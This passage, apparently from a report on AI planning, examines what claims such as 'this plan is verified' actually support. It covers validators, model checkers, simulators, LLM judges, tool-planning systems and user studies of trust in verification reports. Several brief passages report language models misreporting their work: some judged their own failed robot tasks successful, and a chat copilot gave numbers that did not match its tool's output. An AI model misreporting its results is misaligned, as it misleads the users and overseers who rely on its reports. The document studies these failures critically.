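VAL follows a single sequence of states, but a model checker can also handle a plan that might unfold in several ways. Suppose the encoding allows the clinic door to swing shut at any moment. The model checker searches every possibility, finds the run in which the door shuts while the robot picks up the box in step 3, and returns that run as a counterexample. An explanation can then truthfully include the claim that the robot gets stuck if the door shuts during that step.

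One counterexample is enough to show that the encoded plan can fail, but the checker must complete its search before we can say the plan passes. If the search stopped after an hour, we can say only that the checker found no violation in that time.

The sentence about the clinic's four rules needs the list of rules beside it, in the form given to the model checker. The explanation should also mention that the door-first plan passed two of the rules vacuously, because the situations they govern never arose.

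### One run, many runs and a proof

A simulator calculates what happens when the robot carries out the plan in an artificial copy of the building. If nothing in the copy happens by chance, one run settles the result for that starting situation, and repeating it adds nothing. But if a door sometimes swings shut, one successful run is weak evidence. When a plan fails with probability $q$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ runs succeed is

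$$(1-q)^n$$

A plan that fails one time in twenty succeeds on a single run 95% of the time, on all of ten runs 60% of the time and on all of 100 runs less than 1% of the time.

After $n$ successes and no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$:

| Successful runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

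The limit never reaches zero, but a proof can rule out failure completely in the situations it covers. A complete search by a model checker therefore supports the claim "no run fails", while 100 simulated runs support only "none of these runs failed".

Many simulator runs can leave out the same conditions as a proof. If doors in the simulator never shut by themselves, a thousand successful runs don't show whether the plan works when one does. The explanation therefore has to state the relevant settings, such as "in these runs, the door always stayed open".

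A simulator also has to define success. *SIMMER* (2026) introduces a hand-built kitchen simulator with 77 actions and 262 objects. It looks for *latent failures*, which don't stop a plan but ruin its result, as the warm clinic floor ruined the vaccine. Across six language models, at most 17% of a model's plans had no errors, and up to 56% had latent failures, most of them irreversible. A simulator that recorded only whether each plan ran to the end would have missed the latent failures.

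#### Learned simulators

Writing a simulator by hand takes a lot of work, so some systems train one from examples. A learned simulator, or *world model*, predicts what an action will do. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, concludes that their accuracy in approximating the real environment limits their value for vetting an agent's actions.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares planners that look ahead in different simulators and then act in the same test world. A planner that looked ahead in a program that exactly reproduced the test world scored 7.5, the same as one that looked ahead in the test world itself. A planner that looked ahead using a language model's predictions scored 0, below both a simple rule with no look-ahead (5.0) and random actions (3.8).

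The comparison isn't quite even, because the language model was so slow that its planner looked two steps ahead instead of three, and any prediction the program couldn't read counted as "nothing changes". The zero result is a good reason not to plan with this simulator, but it doesn't show how accurate the predictions were, because it may be partly due to bad formatting.

*Verify2Act* (2026) tests learned simulators on a robot that handles objects such as colored blocks. A model that reads both images and text proposes a plan, a world model predicts the result, and a critic accepts or rejects the plan. With a world model called RLA-WM, the system couldn't verify 38% of the plans within its allowed attempts and carried them out anyway. The unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the verified ones.

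Some of these failures came from the robot's handling of the blocks. The check also could not have helped much, because the proposed plan was already correct in 93% of episodes. But the label "verified" would have given a user of that setup no reason to expect a better result. If a system relies on a learned simulator, its explanation should present the result as a prediction and include how often such predictions have been right.

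### Sensor and tool readings

A reading can support a claim about the real building, which none of the checks above can do alone. The claim should include the time, because the facts may change. "The camera detected the box in the storeroom at 8:58" is still true after a nurse takes the box away at 8:59, but "the box is in the storeroom" isn't.

An explanation that cites a software reading may need to give two times. If the robot queries the inventory at 9:00 and gets an entry from 8:00, the explanation should include both. "The inventory listed the box in the storeroom at 9:00" is technically true, but it makes an hour-old entry look current.

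The system should base a claim such as "the box is in the clinic" on a camera image or some other reading made after the last step, not on the agent's own announcement that it has finished. *From Language to Action* (2026) compares language models' verdicts on their own robot tasks with the final state of the simulated world, and finds that the models sometimes treated a failed task as a success.

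### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a plan without an action model, but its approval supports only the claim that it approved the plan. Whether it supports a stronger claim depends on how reliably such models can verify plans. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically when transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn to verify long plans after training on shorter ones.

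They proved that it can in two groups of planning domains. In a *delete-free* domain, no action makes a fact false. In a *well-formed* domain, every effect of an action changes something, so the robot can't open a door that is already open. A transformer can count the actions in a plan, and in a well-formed domain the counts determine which facts hold. For a fact $p$ and starting state $I$, the formula is

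$$v(p) = [p \in I] + (\text{times made true}) - (\text{times made false})$$

where $[p \in I]$ is 1 if the fact holds at the start and 0 if it doesn't. The result $v(p)$ is 1 if the fact holds at the end and 0 if it doesn't.

Counting fails when an action can leave the state unchanged. Suppose someone adds a close-door action, and the robot may close a closed door or open an open one. If the robot opens a closed door twice and then closes it once, the formula gives $0 + 2 - 1 = 1$, although the door is closed. The right method is to find the last action that opened or closed the door. Sarrof and colleagues prove that there are domains of this kind in which transformers can't be expected to learn a method that keeps working on longer plans. Counting would work again if the robot could open only closed doors and close only open ones.

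The experiments fit the theory. They tested small networks, trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions, on plans of 101 to 200. One domain was Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbors. The network did no better than chance when the effect of a press depended on which lights were on, but it did perfectly when a separate action described each combination of lights. In a domain about putting colored balls into bags, accuracy fell with plan length in the version that allowed pointless actions but stayed high in the well-formed version.

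Many standard planning problems are well-formed, including those that the official generators produce for 70% of the domains in a 2023 planning competition for learning systems. But these results don't give an error rate for a commercial language model judging the vaccine delivery. The networks in the experiments were trained for this one task and gave a verdict immediately. A commercial model usually hasn't been trained for it and may write out each state before answering, which the experiments didn't test.

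The judge's error rate has to be measured on plans whose validity has been established in another way. Dantas and colleagues list evaluation by a language model without such plans for comparison as one reason to rate a study at high risk of bias.

A judge's objection can still be useful when its approval isn't, because a person can investigate the objection. The explanation should include it as an open question raised by a language model.

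### Active Epistemic Control

A planning system often uses several of these sources at once, and predictions can then get mixed in with observed facts. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a design that stores *grounded* facts, which come from observation, separately from *beliefs*, which come from a learned predictor. Only grounded facts can support accepting a plan.

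Suppose the vaccine might be in the storeroom or in a cold room down the hall, and a language model has written a plan for each. For every unknown fact that a plan needs, the predictor gives a probability $\mu$ that the fact is true and an uncertainty $\sigma$. The system then does one of two things:

- If $\mu$ is close to one half or $\sigma$ is high, it sends the robot to look. The answer goes into the store of grounded facts.
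- Otherwise it records the prediction as a belief, without looking.

In both cases, the system drops the plans that conflict with the answer. If the predictor predicts with high confidence that the box is in the storeroom, the system drops the cold-room plan. But it can't accept the storeroom plan yet, because nobody has seen the box. A plan passes only if each of its preconditions is a grounded fact or follows logically from grounded facts, and if its actions fit together and reach the goal. The system also can't use beliefs as input for further predictions, so one wrong guess can't make the next one look more certain.

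Qu proves a lower limit on the chance that an accepted plan is feasible. Let $Q$ be the set of facts that the system established after the start, and $\varepsilon(p)$ the highest chance that the answer for fact $p$ is wrong. Then

$$P(\text{plan is feasible}) \geq 1 - \sum_{p \in Q} \varepsilon(p)$$

With three such facts and an error rate of 2% each, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 94%. With thirty, the guarantee drops to 40%. The predictor's errors don't appear in the formula, because no belief can support acceptance. The proof assumes that the initial observations are correct and that the final check is sound. It also assumes the facts stay true, so a system based on it would have to delete old readings when something changes.

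Storing observations and predictions separately also helps with explanations, because a program can then distinguish "the robot saw the box in the storeroom" from "the system predicted that the box was in the storeroom." This matters most for rejected plans. If the system dropped the cold-room plan because of a prediction alone, a user who asks about that plan should be told so. A wrong prediction can remove the only plan that works and leave the user with no plan. Qu describes prediction errors as affecting efficiency and not feasibility, but this is true only of the plans that pass.

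In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the system completed 98.7% of 134 tasks, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier system. The gap is about half a task, too small to show that either system is better. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, it scored 61.36 on tasks like those in training and 58.62 on others. A system that predicts missing facts without checking them scored 60.12 and 54.75.

In a more informative test, removing the final check raised the failure rate in ALFWorld from 2% to 9% and doubled the number of times the system had to replan, from three to six. The good results also depended on learning from failures, since the success rate was only 88% before the first round of corrections. These corrections could include repairs to the inference rules used in the final check, so the check's soundness depended partly on trial and error.

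### Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning

Software agents face a similar problem when they call tools, such as a messaging service or a flight database. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns the list of available tools into a PDDL action model. A tool's required inputs become its preconditions, and its outputs become its effects. A language model turns the user's request into one goal for each result, and a conventional planner works out the order of the calls.

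Suppose a clinic manager writes, "Book a courier for the vaccine, keep it below 8 °C and text the nurse." The agent has tools for booking and texting, but none for controlling temperature, so the language model should put the temperature on a list of requests that no tool can fulfill. This entry stays on the list after the other two tasks are finished, so the final explanation can say that nobody has dealt with the temperature. VAL's record has no such entry, because it contains only what someone formalized. However, the list covers only what the user asked for, and the language model can misread the request.

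Before each call, a program checks that:

- the tool's preconditions hold
- the inputs have the right format
- every input has an acceptable source
- the application's authorization rules allow the call

For each input, the language model has to cite the user's words or an earlier tool response rather than write the value itself, and a program copies or converts the value. The only exceptions are the application's default settings. The record therefore supports the claim that, for example, a phone number came from the staff directory, but not that the number belongs to the right nurse.

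The action model has the same limitation. It records that a value is available, but not which entity it belongs to. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of a user who wants weather forecasts for Paris and Nice. Once the agent has looked up Paris, a latitude is marked as available, so the plan passes the check without a lookup for Nice. A language model has to identify and propose the missing call.

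After a tool call that should complete a task, a program checks the record, and a language model compares the result with the request. The task counts as complete only if the verdict is "supported", not "contradicted" or "unknown". An explanation can then include that the messaging tool reported success and that a language model judged the message to match the request. Because this check runs after the call, it can't stop a text from going to the wrong nurse.

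The planner can also fail in two ways that need different explanations. If it has searched every reachable state without finding a plan, then no sequence of calls that passes the system's checks can fulfill the request with these tools as described. If it stops at its limit of 2,048 states, the system can report only that it found no plan within that limit. Shrestha and colleagues don't report how often each failure happened.

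They compared the system with a plain agent that chooses its own tool calls, using three language models and four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox (average score) | 52.3 → 81.2 | 58.6 → 83.1 | 72.4 → 86.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench (tasks solved) | 47.6% → 58.0% | 53.2% → 64.0% | 60.8% → 66.0% |
| BFCL multi-turn (tasks solved) | 34.0% → 52.0% | 48.0% → 62.0% | 56.5% → 62.5% |
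| τ²-bench retail (tasks solved) | 47.4% → 61.4% | 33.3% → 44.7% | 64.9% → 73.7% |

The gains were smallest with GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the three models, and stronger models might gain even less. The largest gains came from ToolSandbox scenarios in which a tool works only under certain conditions, such as a phone that needs a signal to send a text. In these scenarios, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 62.8 to 98.4. Giving the plain agent the same rules in written notes raised its score only to 79.6, so planning with the rules and enforcing them helped more than stating them.

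Removing the requirement to cite sources lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 3.6 to 5.4 points. Removing the language model that judged the results lowered them by 1.6 to 2.7 points, and on three of the four benchmarks that drop could have been due to chance.

These scores measure task completion but not whether the agent described its work accurately, because a language model writes the final reply and no program compares it with the record. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this, and they haven't measured how often the judging model accepts a wrong result. The system already has a fixed summary of the record, which it uses when the language model's reply is unreadable, and a cautious developer could show that summary every time.

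### Rewriting "This plan is verified safe"

Suppose VAL has passed the door-first plan and the clinic's software displays "This plan is verified safe." The word "verified" leaves out who checked the plan and what the check covered. The word "safe" has no support at all, since VAL tested whether the robot can carry out the steps and where the box ends up. A more accurate report would be:

> VAL, a program that tests plans step by step, found that the robot can carry out all five steps and leave the box in the clinic. It used a written description of the robot and the building. The result applies to the real delivery only if the box is still in the storeroom, where the inventory listed it at 8:00, and the clinic door stays open while the robot picks up the box. Nobody has checked whether the vaccine will stay cold, whether a nurse will know that it has arrived, or whether the box will block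 the doorway.

A program can fill in most of this from a template. It takes the result from the trace and the time from the inventory entry. A person has to pick the assumptions that could plausibly be false, because a complete list would be endless. The last sentence comes from comparing the list of requirements with the tests that VAL ran.

To keep the word "safe", the clinic has to define it first. If it defines "safe" as breaking none of its four rules, and a model checker passes the plan, the report could include "The encoded plan breaks none of the clinic's four safety rules, two of which never applied."

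One objection is that nobody will read this report. At 100 words per report, a hospital with 200 deliveries a day would produce 20,000 words daily. People would soon learn to skip the reports, including the one with a warning that matters. A single sentence might do more good because people would read it.

The objection is right about the length, but it doesn't justify the original sentence, which was false and not merely short. A short report can be true if it claims less:

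> VAL checked only that the robot can follow these steps and leave the box in the clinic. The vaccine will need to go in the refrigerator when it arrives.

This takes 26 words. The word "only" covers every omission without listing them. If a report listed only the temperature as unchecked, readers might assume that somebody had checked everything else. The second sentence gives the nurse something to do about the most harmful omission. The description of VAL and the assumptions that apply to every delivery can go on a separate page, which staff need to read once.

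Some caveats become unnecessary when the system can check the fact itself. If a camera detects the box in the storeroom just before the robot sets out, the report no longer needs the warning about the 8:00 inventory entry. A temperature sensor in the box could likewise replace the general temperature warning with a message that appears only when the vaccine is getting too warm.

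## How people read reports that a plan was verified

A report can state exactly what a checker tested and still mislead someone who skims it. If the clinic's software displays "VAL checked only that the robot can follow these steps and leave the box in the clinic", a busy nurse may remember only that something checked the plan. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to show people such reports. A few studies have done something similar, but most asked users how good a checked plan seemed, not whether they noticed what the check had left out.

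### Rules that the user confirms

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes the predecessor of U-Define. In one example, a family counselor has to escort three relatives to a therapy room one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. The user types the request, and GPT-4 writes a plan. GPT-4 also extracts the rules from the request, fits each one into a template such as "A must happen before B", translates it into temporal logic and then translates it back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right and can ask for a new translation of the others. A model checker then tests the plan against the ticked rules, and both the user and the language model receive either confirmation that the plan is valid or a list of broken rules. The language model gets three attempts before the user has to change something.

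The ticked list doesn't fully show what "valid" covers, because each rule in VeriPlan also has a slider that sets its strictness up to 100%. A plan that breaks a rule set to 100% is invalid, but if it breaks only softer rules, it still counts as valid and the user gets a notice. The model checker also tests the plan against only a sample of the rules, and softer rules are less likely to be in the sample. Two runs with the same rules and slider settings can therefore both end in "valid" after testing the plan against different rules.

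This makes a report with no notice hard to interpret. Suppose half of the language model's plans break a soft rule, and VeriPlan tests that rule in half of its runs. In 100 runs, 50 plans keep the rule, 25 break it and trigger a notice, and 25 break it without triggering one. A third of the 75 reports with no notice are therefore about plans that break the rule. Listing the rules that each run tested would solve the problem.

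Four of the 12 people who tried VeriPlan said they couldn't tell what the slider percentages did. Six used the sliders to steer the language model, raising the strictness of rules it kept breaking and lowering the strictness of rules it followed well. But lowering a rule's strictness also makes the checker less likely to test it, so these users might not have heard about it if the next plan broke the rule.

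#### What the 12 participants said

Lee and colleagues recruited the 12 participants through university mailing lists and gave each of them two of three planning tasks. For each task, participants used four versions of the tool in random order: the full version, one without sliders, one without the step for translating and confirming rules, and a plain language model. They rated each version on seven-point scales.

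They found the full version significantly more useful than each of the other three. They also gave it higher ratings for plan quality and satisfaction than they gave the plain language model or the version without rule confirmation. Ease of use did not differ significantly.

The version without rule confirmation still had a model checker, but five participants gave up on that version after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong and they couldn't correct them. One said that they would have to double-check every solution anyway, so it would be quicker to work out a plan themselves. Once these participants saw that the checker was using the wrong rules, they did not simply accept "valid" as correct. This is encouraging, although a wrong rule on the screen is much easier to notice than a missing one.

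The evidence on missing rules is more limited. Five participants said that seeing a rambling request turned into a list of rules helped them organize their thoughts and check that they had included everything they needed. Lee and colleagues didn't count how many rules people added for this reason, or how many they still forgot.

Ten of the 12 wanted the tool to suggest fixes as well as list broken rules, such as a slightly looser time limit. One asked for a warning when a rule was too important to loosen, such as a safety rule. The tool would need this warning because weakening a rule is often the easiest way to get a plan to pass. A report on the final plan should therefore list the rules the user loosened.

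Participants described the model checker as a "safety net", and Lee and colleagues count participants' reduced worry about undetected errors as a benefit. Less worry is a benefit only if the plans really had fewer errors, but the study measured perceived rather than actual plan quality. A fifth version with a fake checker that passed or rejected plans at random would have shown how much of the higher rating came from the checking itself and how much from the appearance of checking.

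### Hard rules and soft preferences

U-Define drops the sliders and asks the user to sort requirements into hard rules and soft preferences. A model checker checks the hard rules. A language model judges the soft preferences, such as a relaxed pace on vacation, by giving the plan one to five stars and explaining its rating. The tool shows three plans at a time, with the one that breaks the fewest hard rules first.

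Lee and colleagues had 12 everyday users plan a vacation, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the tool. The table compares the full version with the other three. "Rounds" is the number of times users went back to fix their constraints.

| Full version compared with | Quality of plans | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules only | No clear difference | Higher | Higher | More |
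| Soft preferences only | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | Fewer |
| Neither | Higher | Higher | Higher | Fewer |

In the second row, removing the model checker made no clear difference to any rating. This suggests that ratings are a poor way to find out whether users can tell a completed search from a language model's opinion. With only 12 participants, it doesn't show that people liked the two versions equally.

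The number of rounds is also hard to interpret. Participants said they needed fewer rounds with the full version than with the version that had neither kind of constraint, largely because the hard rules spared them from checking plans themselves. That saved time if the checker's verdicts were right, but the tool sometimes mistranslated rules, and if a verdict was wrong, users stopped looking too soon. The version with only hard rules had the fewest rounds of the versions compared here, partly because each check took about three minutes, which discouraged people from experimenting.

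Some users tested the checker before trusting it. Nine said they were satisfied with how the tool enforced hard rules, particularly after switching individual rules on and off. One person planning a wedding compared versions with and without a rule about formal portraits, and saw that the tool consistently checked for the portraits only when the rule was there. This is a small version of planting faults to see whether a checker catches them, and it works only for rules the user has thought of.

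Users were much less forgiving when they caught the tool misreading a hard rule or missing a violation than when it missed a preference. One user called a single rule that the tool kept failing to check "a deal breaker". These reactions show that people can find a checker's mistakes by comparing the plan with rules they wrote a few minutes earlier, but not how often they succeed, because users can't report mistakes in an interview if they didn't notice them.

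Users responded less favorably to the judge's explanations. Five found them wordy, full of jargon or "opinion-like", and five others said the explanations had little effect on which plan they chose. One asked how a plan could get five stars when it had broken some hard rules. Without prompting, these users correctly treated the judge's verdict as an opinion.

#### Experts and the rules they forgot to write

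Six professionals then used U-Define on tasks from their own jobs. They were a construction superintendent with 32 years of experience, an interior designer, a grant accountant, and three university staff who organize events or advise students. The professionals rated the quality of U-Define's plans lower than the everyday users had. The checker's logic didn't fit many of their rules, such as a budget of $3,500, a requirement for at least one faculty speaker, and permits that take a month to arrive.

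All six also struggled to remember and enter their rules. They had followed many of them for so long that they did so without thinking, and four ended up simplifying their tasks. So a check can miss a requirement even when the person asking for the plan knows it.

The experts mostly read the list of broken hard rules, which they found quick and factual. Two wanted to see it before the plan so that they could decide whether the plan was worth reading. That saves time when the list is long. An empty list is riskier because a reader may take it as permission to skip the plan, and these experts found faults that no rule covered by reading the plan. The designer was surprised to see a week set aside for installing a toilet, which usually takes a day. A university manager noticed that the tool had counted "one year" as twelve months, when the manager meant a nine-month academic year.

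Lee and colleagues propose showing users which part of each rule the model checker tested and which part got only a looser check. They haven't tried this yet. It would help with a rule like the one about permits, but not with a rule the expert never typed.

### Judging plans and asking about them

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, a 2025 study, recorded both people's ratings and whether they made the right decision. Thirty people recruited online judged eight plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. Two plans came from a conventional planner that was always right. The other six came from three versions of GPT-4o that were right half the time: a plain one, one with explanations, and one that let people pick a step from which to revise the plan.

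People judged 76% of plans correctly with the plain version and 88% with explanations, a significant difference. However, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct. People read the explanation before deciding, whereas with the plain version they learned the answer only after deciding. The result therefore shows mainly that people do better when told the answer. More surprisingly, they still judged 12% of the plans with explanations incorrectly. Some may not have read the explanation carefully or may not have believed it.

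Explanations had no clear effect on how much people said they trusted the planner, which makes sense because half of them explained why its plan was wrong. Trust in the conventional planner rose from 5.68 to 6.27 on a seven-point scale after people read that its plan was correct. This is some evidence that a statement of correctness raises trust, but the statement was always true, so the study didn't test statements that were false or covered only part of what matters.

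People judged only 69% of plans correctly with the version that revised its plans, but their trust after the revision was 4.45, compared with 3.85 for the plain version. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may assume a revised plan is a corrected one. If a larger study confirmed this, it would be a problem for planning loops, where every candidate after the first is a revision and late passes deserve less trust than early ones.

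#### PlanCopilot

A user may also want to ask questions about a plan. In *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, Horn and Gnad tested PlanCopilot, a 2026 chat program that uses OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.4 to operate an existing tool, PlanPilot. PlanPilot reasons about every plan up to a chosen length. It can count those plans and identify unavoidable actions, so it can support a claim that the robot "must" do something within that length, which the trace of a single plan can't. The language model only picks the commands and puts the results into English.

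Ten people with no experience of PlanPilot attempted 12 tasks with both PlanCopilot and PlanPilot's typed commands, such as counting the remaining plans or forbidding one block from being stacked on another. They completed all 12 with PlanCopilot and an average of 9.5 with PlanPilot. Their total time averaged 16 minutes with PlanCopilot and 45 with PlanPilot. On a ten-point scale for ease, they rated PlanCopilot from 7 to 10 and PlanPilot from 1 to 5.

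These are large gains in usability, but the language model still misreported some results. In one logged case it gave a number that didn't match PlanPilot's output. When asked for the action that left the most plans open, it sometimes picked one that left fewer. Horn and Gnad describe such errors as rare and say users could recover with a follow-up question. They didn't measure how often users noticed an error without help, and a user has no reason to ask about a number that looks plausible. One participant did remark that the language model could be wrong.

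#### Explanations that a reader can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions with AI advice only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Its main example is a program that claims there is a way through a maze. People given only the claim must trust it or solve the maze themselves, but if the program also draws the path, they can follow it to check the claim.

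Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but showing people the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation worked as well. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published.

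Some claims are harder for a reader to verify than others. A path through the maze proves that there is a way out, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a rejected plan doesn't prove that a delivery is impossible. One path also doesn't show that the exit it reaches is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld suggest that to verify this, people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

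They also point out that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task. For the vaccine, this suggests a division of labor. A nurse who rechecks whether the robot's hand is empty at step 2 is repeating work that VAL does better. But the nurse knows that vaccine has to stay cold, and VAL has no such information. The nurse can apply that knowledge to the sentence "The plan ends with the box on the clinic floor," even though that result passed every test, but not to "VAL accepted this plan."

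### When a verdict comes with reasons

The closest experiment on verdicts and reliance tested factual claims rather than plans. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had searched the web, collected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups, averaging about 72 people, saw different parts of the assistant's work.

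The results below come from 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdict was right for about 60% of them.

| What people saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% judged correctly | 61.5% judged correctly |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better than without help | No clear change |
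| Verdict and confidence | Better than without help | Worse than without help |
| Verdict, quotations and reasoning | 86% | Worse than without help |

People relied too much on a wrong verdict when it came with reasons or a confidence score, despite warnings in several places that the assistant could be wrong. A bare verdict didn't clearly mislead them, but that result was close to the usual threshold for significance, so it is weak evidence that bare verdicts are harmless. Only the search results and quotations without a verdict helped people when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

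The problem persisted in a later round, when people had become better at the task without help. The quotations no longer made a difference, and people who saw the assistant's full output did significantly worse overall than those who worked alone.

This result is awkward for explanations drawn from a check, because they usually consist of a verdict and reasons. However, Jain and colleagues' assistant was wrong about what it judged in about 40% of these cases, whereas a sound validator's pass can mislead only about what the validator didn't test. If people respond to such a pass as they did to the assistant's wrong verdicts, a clear and accurate explanation of why the steps work would make them more likely to approve a plan that leaves the vaccine on a warm floor.

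Even experts may trust a wrong plan too much. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking language models' answers about food science, cites a study in which experts on knowledge graphs trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams. A diagram of a plan's causal links could have the same effect. Half of VeriPlan's users said its map-like layout made the plan easier to understand, but nobody tested whether it also made wrong plans more convincing.

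### An experiment on unchecked requirements

None of these studies tests whether people who read that a plan passed a check will notice a requirement the check didn't cover, though that experiment wouldn't be hard to run. The VeriPlan and U-Define studies recorded impressions, the 2025 trust study used only true and complete verdicts, and Jain and colleagues' assistant made ordinary mistakes.

Participants would read plans for deliveries in a clinic and either approve each one or send it back with a reason. Every plan would really have passed VAL. Half would be good plans, a quarter would let the vaccine get warm, and a quarter would leave the box blocking a doorway. Each participant would see only one kind of report, because a warning in one report would probably change how they read the next:

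| Group | Report shown with the plan |
|---|---|
| No report | Nothing |
| Label | "This plan is verified." |
| Scope | "VAL checked only that the robot can follow these steps and leave the box in the clinic." |
| Scope and warning | The same sentence, and "Nobody has checked whether the vaccine will stay cold." |
| Scope and reasons | The same sentence, and an explanation of what each step is for |

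*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools that help people judge AI answers, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. It measures reliance by how often people accept an answer as correct. The main measure here would likewise be approvals. Let $a_g$ be the share of good plans that a group approves and $a_b$ the share of bad ones. A report helps people tell them apart if it raises

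$$a_g - a_b$$

Judging reports by $a_b$ alone would favor a report so alarming that people reject every plan. Their written reasons matter too, since someone who rejects the warm-vaccine plan because the robot takes too long hasn't noticed the temperature problem.

If the label group approved more bad plans than the group with no report, the word "verified" would be harmful. The warning group would show whether naming one omission makes people overlook another. People in that group should catch the warm vaccine more often than people who read only the scope, but they might also miss the blocked doorway more often. Comparing the scope group with the group that also got reasons would show whether Jain and colleagues' finding also applies to plans.

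The experiment would need far more people than the planning studies had. For example, the label might raise approval of a bad plan from 40% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 173 people in each group if each person judged one bad plan. It would need fewer if each person judged several.

Afterward, the researchers should ask all participants whether vaccine has to stay cold and whether a box may block a clinic doorway. People who don't know these things can't notice the fault, however the report is worded. If people who do know them miss the fault just as often without a report as with one, the wording isn't causing the misses, and a temperature sensor would help the clinic more than rewording the report.
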